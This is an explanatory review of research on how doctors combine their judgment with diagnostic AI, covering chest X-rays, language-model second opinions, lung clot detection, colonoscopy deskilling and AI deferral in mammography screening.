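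In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of work. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve on that better performer when the person alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone outperformed the person. Because the average covers so many tasks and older systems, it is weak evidence about a particular clinic. It also does not explain why people fail to benefit from a more accurate AI.

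### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation through an experiment first reported in 2023. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and showed them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to give its probability and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

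The radiologist saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a pale patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

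Most chest findings have no definitive test like a biopsy, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each finding and counted it as present if the average was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists, so a radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would score lower. The specialists had seen the patient's history, which made the test harder for the AI.

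The main results cover two broad findings: pale areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists on these findings, with an area under the curve of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probabilities with the radiologists' reached 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added useful information.

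The radiologists did not achieve that gain themselves. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to that verdict. Only 48 per cent of radiologists did better with the AI than without it, and readings with the AI took about 4 per cent longer.

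On average, the AI made little difference because gains in some cases offset losses in others. It helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, and usually right, that there was nothing to find.

### How to combine two opinions

More information should never make a perfectly rational reader worse on average. Bayes' rule describes how she would use it. She starts with the odds of a finding, which are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A probability of 60 per cent gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5. She then multiplies these by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it:

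new odds = own odds × likelihood ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues allowed for readers who give either opinion the wrong weight:

new odds = (own odds)^*d* × (likelihood ratio)^*b*.

A perfect reader has *b* = *d* = 1. If *b* is 0, she ignores the AI. For the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without AI, the estimated weight was 0.88 on the radiologist's own view (*d*) and 0.26 on the AI (*b*).

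Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have an opacity. For one patient, a radiologist puts the chance at 40 per cent and the AI puts it at 5 per cent. If the AI's probabilities are right on average, its likelihood ratio is the odds it gives for this patient divided by the odds for all patients, (5/95)/(20/80), or 0.21. If this evidence is also independent of the radiologist's, she should lower her estimate to 12 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, she lowers it only to 32 per cent.

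This error wastes good advice, but a different mistake caused the harm. With this error, her judgment still moves in the right direction, so the error cannot by itself make her perform worse than she did without the AI.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so she has already taken into account much of what affects the AI's output. To use that output properly, she has to consider what it adds given her own assessment of the patient.

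Suppose a clinician gives each of 100 patients a 60 per cent chance of having an opacity, and 60 of them do have one. The AI usually gives such patients a high probability too. It gives about 30 per cent to only 6 of the 60 patients with an opacity and 8 of the 40 without. So when the AI gives one of these patients about 30 per cent, the chance of an opacity is 6 in 14, and the clinician should lower her estimate from 60 to 43 per cent.

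But 30 per cent is higher than the 20 per cent for patients in general. If she treats the AI's output as independent of what she has seen, it looks like evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7. With the weights from the experiment, she raises her estimate to 62 per cent:

| AI's probability | Radiologist's own | Correct combination | With the weights from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
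| 5% | 40% | 12% | 32% |
| 30% | 60% | 43% | 62% |

The patients in this table are invented, but the radiologists in the experiment behaved in the same way. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their estimates on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. Only the model with both errors reproduced this, among those that Agarwal and colleagues compared.

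In 22.5 per cent of the assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own would shift her estimate in the wrong direction. In these assessments, seeing the AI's output moved radiologists 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict, whereas combining the evidence correctly would have brought them 8.5 points closer. The calculation assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture all the information in the image that both she and the AI used, which nobody can check directly.

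A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled by it in particular cases, as the mammography readers were. The two errors partly offset each other. If someone persuaded the radiologist in the second row to give the AI full weight without teaching her about the overlap, her estimate would rise to 72 per cent instead of 62. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would help in the first row but do harm in the second.

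Before they started, the radiologists read about the AI's tested performance, saw its output for fifty example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of the radiologists a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

A hospital could have the radiologist enter her own probability and then use a formula to combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues warn that she might change what she enters to steer the result. She would also have to explain to the patient a decision based on the formula, even though it would depend partly on an AI probability that came without an explanation.

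### Which radiologists gained

Martin (*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, 2026) analysed the same 227 radiologists on all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. He counted an assessment as correct if it fell on the same side of 50 per cent as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.09 per cent without AI and 90.61 per cent with it.

Less accurate radiologists, who had more errors to correct, tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more than those who were over- or underconfident. A radiologist who knows how often she is right can better judge when to defer to the AI. The differences were small, at about half a percentage point for a typical difference in how well confidence matched accuracy, and Martin describes them as associations. An earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists found that unaided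 performance did not reliably predict who would benefit.

Experiments outside radiology had similar results. Online participants who judged from photographs whether people were over 21 gained more from AI if they were less accurate or knew their own accuracy better. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people put too much weight on their own first assessment even when the AI gave a plain recommendation instead of a probability. The format of the chest X-ray advice is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

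### Who should read which X-ray

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity, using only the AI's probability to decide who reads the X-ray. Under that assignment, the AI's output stands when it is confident, and a radiologist reads the image when it is uncertain, usually without seeing the AI's output.

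How many cases the AI should decide alone depends on the cost of a missed finding relative to a radiologist's time, priced at $10 a patient. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of cases. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, most of those cases would go to a radiologist who also saw the AI's output.

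Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, took a different approach with data from 159 of the radiologists. They trained a network to predict, from the X-ray itself and the AI's probability, whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI would come closest to the specialists' verdict. They then tested it on 65 new X-rays. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

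| | Airspace opacity | Heart or central chest |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Radiologist with AI for every X-ray | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Reader chosen for each X-ray | 0.795 | 0.768 |

Clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone on one finding and worse on the other, in the same patients. For abnormalities of the heart or central chest, even choosing the reader case by case was no better than using the AI throughout. A hospital would therefore have to find out for each task whether clinicians improve on the AI.

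Gao and colleagues then charged for the radiologist's time. A cost of 0.02 means that consulting her is worthwhile only if it should bring the estimate at least two percentage points closer to the specialists' verdict. Each of the 65 X-rays counts twice here, once for each finding:

| Cost of consulting a radiologist | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 43 | 69 |
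| 0.02 | 94 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 125 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 130 | 0 | 0 |

When using a radiologist had no cost, the network chose the radiologist and AI together for more than half of the assessments, which does not fit the earlier conclusion that the two should rarely work on the same case. When a cost was added, the network almost never chose them together. The two analyses used different measures of error, and 65 X-rays are too few to settle the question.

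Gao and colleagues also left out the readings in which radiologists had the patient's history, which was the only information in the experiment that clearly improved their estimates and that the AI did not have. This omission makes radiologists look less useful than they would be at work. However, the AI is an academic system from 2019, and a better one would shift more cases in favor of the AI alone.

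### Doctors with a language model

A chest X-ray AI gives a number, and the doctor has to work out what it adds to what she already knows. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text, can also give reasons and answer questions about them. Ammeling and colleagues objected that a physician cannot exchange arguments with a decision-support system, but she at least appears to be able to do so with a language model.

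In 2024, Goh and colleagues published the first randomised trial of doctors using a large language model for diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Half used their usual reference sources, and the other half used GPT-4 as well as those sources. Raters who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

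GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases, but almost all of its advantage disappeared when doctors used it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have asked poor questions, held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they did not test these explanations. The last two explanations would fit how the radiologists used their AI's probabilities.

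Later trials found more benefit for the doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a test of language models as a source of second opinions, summarises two of them. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested the AI as the source of either the first opinion or the second. In both cases, doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources. Neither trial showed that the doctor and the model together were better than the model alone.

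However, written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient, decided which symptoms matter and put them in order. A doctor in a clinic has to do that work herself, and can notice that a patient is frightened or has left something out. The results therefore apply to the part of diagnosis that comes after the facts have been collected and written down.

### What doctors did when the model disagreed

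In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study of skin conditions, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system based on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and links its answer to the sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

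The physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent with CORA. From the published counts one can also work out how CORA did alone. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
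| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

Choosing the right answer whenever either the physician or CORA had it would have given a score of 692, or 94 per cent. The physicians fell 84 short of that. They lost 61 answers by keeping their own when CORA was right, and 17 by giving up their own when CORA was wrong. In the other six, they changed a right answer even though CORA had agreed with it. They lost more than three times as many answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice, which is roughly what one would expect from the low weight they gave the AI.

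The 17 still matter. If the system leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, it has harmed that patient, regardless of its effect on average results.

Every physician answered alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the question. The last row suggests that this effect was small, since no physician who was wrong at first corrected the answer when CORA was also wrong. A greater concern is that the model may have seen the questions in training, because they came from public collections. On free-text questions from newer case reports, CORA with Llama 4 was right only 62.2 per cent of the time, although scores on the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

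The model was also not the strongest available. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while no model without the search exceeded 92.7 per cent. As models improve, a doctor who follows correct advice in only two out of three disagreements will fall further behind the AI alone.

### Reasons that persuade

CORA's sources were meant to help physicians tell good answers from bad ones. To see whether they did, we can take the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

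| | CORA right | Physician changed her answer | CORA wrong | Physician changed her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 121 | 93 | 23 | 15 |
| No source seemed to | 50 | 17 | 25 | 2 |

Physicians usually deferred to CORA when they thought a source supported its answer, whether the answer was right (77 per cent) or wrong (65 per cent). They seldom deferred without such a source, so the sources increased both the benefit of good advice and the danger of bad advice.

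In these disagreements, physicians saw support for 71 per cent of CORA's right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a source that seemed to support CORA should therefore have raised the odds that it was right by about half. Yet the share of physicians who changed their answer rose from 25 per cent without such a source to 75 per cent with one. When no source seemed to support CORA, it was still right in 50 of 75 cases, and physicians got most of those 50 wrong by keeping their own answers.

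The dangerous cell of the table (15 of 23) is based on very few decisions. The physicians themselves also judged the sources, so a doctor who already doubted her first answer may have been more inclined to see support for another. An experiment that randomly showed or hid the sources could separate their effect from that of existing doubt.

Other evidence supports this. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, despite a fair number of errors in the explanations. In the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians described earlier, the planted errors misled doctors even though only three of the six cases were affected and the doctors could choose how much to consult the model.

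*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The review suggests that the effect of advice depends on how easily a doctor can check it. She can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but to check a diagnosis argued in fluent prose, she has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this idea directly, but it would explain why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis.

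### Where the model's reasons come from

A model's written reasons may not record how it reached its answer, though a doctor might assume they do. The same network writes both, and it can produce a sound medical argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that written rationales, like heatmaps, can therefore persuade without being faithful.

Sources have an advantage here because a doctor can check them without knowing anything about the network. In the CORA study, however, physicians judged that only 61 per cent of the individual sources supported the answer they accompanied. A supporting source also doesn't show what produced the answer. On the multiple-choice questions, searching for sources improved Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model could evidently have answered most of them without searching. On the newer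 case reports, searching improved accuracy by 10.9 points, so the sources must have contributed more there.

Wadden's clinician would be better able to explain a diagnosis with such a system than with a score and a circle, because she could compare the cited guideline with her patient and base her explanation on it. If the guideline fits, her explanation is good even if the model reached its answer differently. But judging the fit is difficult, as shown by the 15 decisions in which a physician dropped a right answer because of a source.

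Being able to question the model brings another risk. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines what happens when a clinician tells a language model what she suspects. Her idea can appear in the model's later output and look like an independent conclusion. If she treats it as one, she counts her own opinion twice, as the radiologists did with the evidence in the X-ray.

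An invented case shows how large that mistake can be. A doctor thinks a patient is 60 per cent likely to have pneumonia. Suppose a model that has not been given her opinion diagnoses pneumonia in 80 per cent of cases when she is right and 20 per cent when she is wrong. If it diagnoses pneumonia, her estimate should rise to 86 per cent. If she mentions pneumonia first, the model might agree in 90 per cent of cases when she is right and 80 per cent when she is wrong. The same reply, word for word, should then raise her estimate only to 63 per cent.

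A clinician can reduce the influence of her own suspicion on the AI's answer by describing the patient before she mentions it. Some influence will remain, because her suspicion also affects which symptoms she chooses to type in.

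## What changes after months and years of working with AI

Most of the experiments in which the AI gave wrong advice lasted only a few reading sessions. A hospital may use the same system for years, and in that time its doctors can learn when to trust it or get out of the habit of checking it. Surveys measure how far radiologists say they would trust AI, and hospital records show how often they accept its results.

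### Five years of AI for lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used such records to study the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30 per cent of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of treated patients. To find a clot, a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in vessels filled with bright dye.

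The study covers 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, signed by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. The system's eight sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. The agreement figures come from the 53,880 scans, read by 169 radiologists, that had both an AI result and a diagnosis.

When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a heatmap over the key image. Other scans get a grey mark. But a typical radiologist had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software served mainly as a second opinion.

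On average, radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive results and 97 per cent of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But only about one scan in ten shows a clot, which makes agreement on negative results easy. Someone who ignored the AI and called a random tenth of scans positive would agree with 90 per cent of its negative results and 10 per cent of its positive ones. The number of disagreements was almost the same in each direction, with radiologists rejecting about 940 positive results and diagnosing a clot after about 850 negative ones.

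Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the AI's positive results in the first year but only about 12 per cent by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They continued to find clots in 2 to 3 per cent of the scans that the AI had marked negative. This is mildly reassuring, because they would have found fewer of these clots if they had stopped searching after seeing a negative result.

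### Differences between radiologists

After five years, some radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive results, while others rejected almost none. In the first year, radiologists near the top of the range rejected about 65 per cent. That figure fell to 30 per cent by the second year and rose to about 50 per cent by the fifth, while the median rejection rate fell from about 20 per cent to zero.

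Chance must explain part of this spread. The 44 radiologists who read the fewest scans had about seven each, so the typical radiologist in this group would have seen at most one positive AI result, and rejecting it would give a rejection rate of 100 per cent. The next 41 had about 40 scans each, or roughly four positive results. These extreme rates are therefore weak evidence of how much a particular radiologist trusts the software.

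Women rejected 11.6 per cent of positive results and men 18.0 per cent. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers made several comparisons, and one could reach that level by chance. They found no clear pattern by experience, number of scans read or time of day.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did so for about 26 per cent of alerts agreed with 91 per cent of positive results. Agreement was about 81 per cent both among those who rarely looked (8 per cent of alerts) and among those who looked most often (45 per cent). The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked bypassed the software, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but the data are crude because the system recorded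 every look as lasting one minute, so nobody can distinguish a glance from a careful check.

### Later scans, workload and deaths

If a radiologist overrules the AI, a later scan might help show who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that only about 74 of them had begun with a disagreement:

| Result of the second scan | Only the radiologist had found a clot (about 48 patients) | Only the AI had found a clot (about 26 patients) |
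|---|---|---|
| Neither found a clot | 26 | 17 |
| Both found a clot | 7 | 8 |
| Only the radiologist found one | 15 | 1 |
| Only the AI found one | 0 | 0 |

Both later found clots in the eight patients in the last column. The radiologist may have wrongly dismissed these clots at first, or they may have formed afterwards. The 26 patients in the first row may never have had a clot, or treatment may have cleared it. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36 per cent of follow-up scans, so a negative second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. Most patients also had no second scan, and those who did were probably sicker or harder to diagnose.

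Radiologists read an average of 10.4 of these scans a month after the AI arrived, up from 5.3, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis hardly changed (3.6 against 3.7 hours). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI may have improved the workflow. However, those hours include the wait for the scan, so they don't measure reading speed. The number of radiologists reading these scans also fell from 309 to 187, and demand for scans had been growing long before the AI arrived.

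The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but their table shows that deaths within 30 days of a patient's first scan rose from 4.34 to 5.13 per cent, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Deaths within 90 days also rose, from 7.05 to 7.73 per cent, while deaths within a year hardly changed. Because the comparison does not adjust for how ill the patients were, it does not show either that the AI harmed anyone or that it left mortality unchanged. The later period included the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 per cent.

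### Why radiologists stopped disagreeing

Radiologists may have rejected fewer positive results because they had learned that the software was usually right. They may also have stopped checking it, or worried about being blamed for dismissing a correct alert. Which of these explanations is true matters a great deal to patients, and it depends on how many of the AI's positive results were false alarms. Suppose that the AI flags 100 scans in each period:

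| False alarms among the 100 | First year: radiologists reject 30 | Second year: radiologists reject 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | They reject at least 20 real clots | They reject at least 2 real clots |
| 30 | They could be right every time | They accept at least 18 false alarms |

The published rejection rates are consistent with both rows. In the first, growing trust means more patients with clots get treatment. In the second, at least 18 people are diagnosed with clots they do not have and may take blood thinners, which can cause bleeding.

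We cannot tell from earlier tests of similar software which row is closer. A meta-analysis cited in the study found an average sensitivity of 88 per cent and specificity of 86 per cent. If a tenth of scans showed clots, software that accurate would flag about 21 per cent of all scans. This system flagged 10.7 per cent, so it must have raised far fewer false alarms.

The rejection rate may also have fallen partly for reasons other than a change in the radiologists. The researchers counted years from the first introduction in 2019, but several sites joined later, so the second-year figure includes radiologists who had used the AI for less than two years. The first year also covered the start of the pandemic, and the developers kept improving the software's interface. If later patients had larger, more obvious clots, the rejection rate would have fallen without any change in how radiologists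 judged the alerts.

To tell these explanations apart, specialists could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. Researchers would count how often the same radiologists rejected real clots and how often they rejected false alarms. If the radiologists' trust in the AI had become better founded, they would reject fewer real clots but about as many false alarms. If they were only deferring to the AI more, they would reject fewer of both. A change in patients or software would instead alter the mix of real clots and false alarms among the flagged scans.

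Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate whether the AI changed radiologists' skill and patients' health, using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. They have not yet reported those results.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

Even if doctors are right to trust an AI system, they may become worse at working without it. This matters in a screening programme that never switches its AI off, because when the software misses a cancer, the radiologist has to find it unaided.

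The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. A processor then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after:

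| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

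The third row makes this explanation less convincing. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well with it on as they did before it was introduced. A meta-analysis cited in the study found that AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 points on average, yet these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had before. Chance could explain that difference, but something other than dependence may also have reduced detection, whether or not the AI was on.

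One possible explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the extra work may have tired the doctors or left them less time. This is possible, but the diagnostic examinations partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

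Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have revealed such a change.

The fall was also largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate (39.7 per cent), as one would expect if that rate was unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, did not change.

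In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were reallocating their skills. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This would be harmless, or even useful, as long as the doctor could still cope when the software failed. The study measured neither of those tasks, so it cannot test the idea. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better-controlled trials.

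Their result also raises a doubt about trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI. If using AI makes doctors worse on the cases they handle alone, the comparison will exaggerate its benefit. In MASAI, the same radiologists read both groups. In the control group, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women up to the safety check. Subtracting the counts at that point from the final totals gives a rate of about 4.5 per 1,000 afterwards. Chance could easily explain the drop, so it is no evidence of lost skill, but researchers could look for lost skill by tracking the control group's detection rate over time.

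### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so this measure is easier to collect than adenomas but less well tested:

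| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse after using it than before. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times those before (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The figure in Poland was 0.69, below that range. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible.

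The two studies tested different situations, because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Or AI may not have caused the Polish decline at all.

The Norwegian result is harder to interpret for less experienced doctors. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary practice during that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

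Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though ordinary learning may again have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors. Together, these studies make a general loss of skill seem less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. They provide little evidence about mammography, where radiologists search still images and may use AI every day for years.

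### Recording disagreements and testing with known cases

Doctors can keep their skills and still check the AI less carefully. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line in a log every time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, he argues, the log would show where the AI fails in their own department. He cites no test of whether keeping such a log improves decisions.

The lung clot study gives some idea of what a log could achieve. The hospital system already recorded who disagreed with the AI and when, and these records revealed the fall in rejections. They were not enough to explain it, partly because they did not include the radiologists' reasons.

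Radiologists can quickly record why they changed an assessment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a short reader study in which trainee radiologists said whether they changed an assessment because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, because they trusted it more than themselves, or for another reason. A radiologist who gives the first reason can explain the change to a patient. The second reason would identify cases like Carin's, in which the radiologist acts on the score without seeing anything suspicious herself.

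A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed does not appear in a log of their disagreements. Hospitals could look for such errors by adding old examinations with known outcomes to the normal reading queue, including some with cancers that the AI had missed. Staff would remove these cases before anyone contacted a patient.

Suppose a radiologist normally finds 70 per cent of the cancers that the AI misses. In a test of 20 such cases, she would find about 14. If reliance on the AI cut her rate to 40 per cent, she would find about eight. Twenty cases would usually be enough to reveal a fall that large, but not a fall to 60 per cent, or 12 cases. The experiments in Cologne and Nottingham show that wrong advice can expose reliance on AI, but not that regular testing would reduce it.

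### Practice without AI and monitoring the software

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, that much practice did not prevent it, and if the cause was something else, the study does not support prescribing such practice.

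Working without AI is still useful for measuring skill. Van de Sande and colleagues also advise hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Given the Polish figures, it seems worth adding a third measurement, taken before AI is introduced. Without that baseline, the centres would have seen only that detection was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it, which looks like a benefit.

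The software also needs checking, because a doctor's well-founded trust can become misplaced if the software or the scanners change. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of a model that hospitals were already using to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed, but independent researchers found an area under the curve of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

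A hospital can most easily monitor how often the software raises an alert. At the alert rate in the American study, a hospital that does 1,000 lung scans a month would expect about 107 alerts. By chance, the number would fall between about 88 and 126 in 19 months out of 20. A count of 150 would be a reason to investigate within weeks, long before anyone could count missed clots. But the hospital would not see a change in this count if the software began to miss some clots and raised the same number of extra false alarms.

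Clauser recommends regular tests on a hospital's own cases, which could reveal errors of that kind after a software update. But if the hospital buys a new scanner, the old test set will not reveal a problem, because all its images came from the old machine. The hospital then has to collect new images and wait for reliable diagnoses, which can take two years for mammograms that radiologists have cleared. Until then, the radiologists' own reading is the main safeguard against cancers that the software misses.

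## Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In an arrangement called deferral, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and passes the others to a clinician. Deferral appeals to screening programmes because nearly all mammograms are normal and radiologists are scarce. However, women whose mammograms are decided by the AI lose the safeguard of a radiologist's own reading.

### Two thresholds

The German study's system grew out of one that Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues called "decision referral" in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). The idea of leaving mammograms unread is slightly older. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish study of past examinations in which Dembrower and colleagues assigned women with low scores to a "no radiologist" stream.

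Decision referral works like this:

1. The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is below a lower threshold, the examination counts as normal.
3. If it is above an upper threshold, the examination counts as suspicious.
4. If it lies between the two, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's opinion.

In their main setting, Leibig and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that 97 per cent of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98 per cent of healthy women scored below it. They then tested the rule on 82,851 past examinations from two German sites whose images the developers had not used:

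| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologist overall, but the two together did better than either alone because the AI made most of its mistakes on examinations with mid-range scores, which a radiologist read instead. On the examinations the AI decided, its area under the curve was 0.982, better than the radiologists' performance on the same examinations.

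A programme can also set the thresholds to clear more examinations or to raise sensitivity. With a lower threshold that let the AI clear more examinations and a stricter upper one, the AI correctly cleared 73.8 per cent of examinations, and sensitivity was about the same as the radiologist's. The most cautious setting raised sensitivity to 93.3 per cent but cleared only 44.5 per cent and caused more false alarms than the radiologist did.

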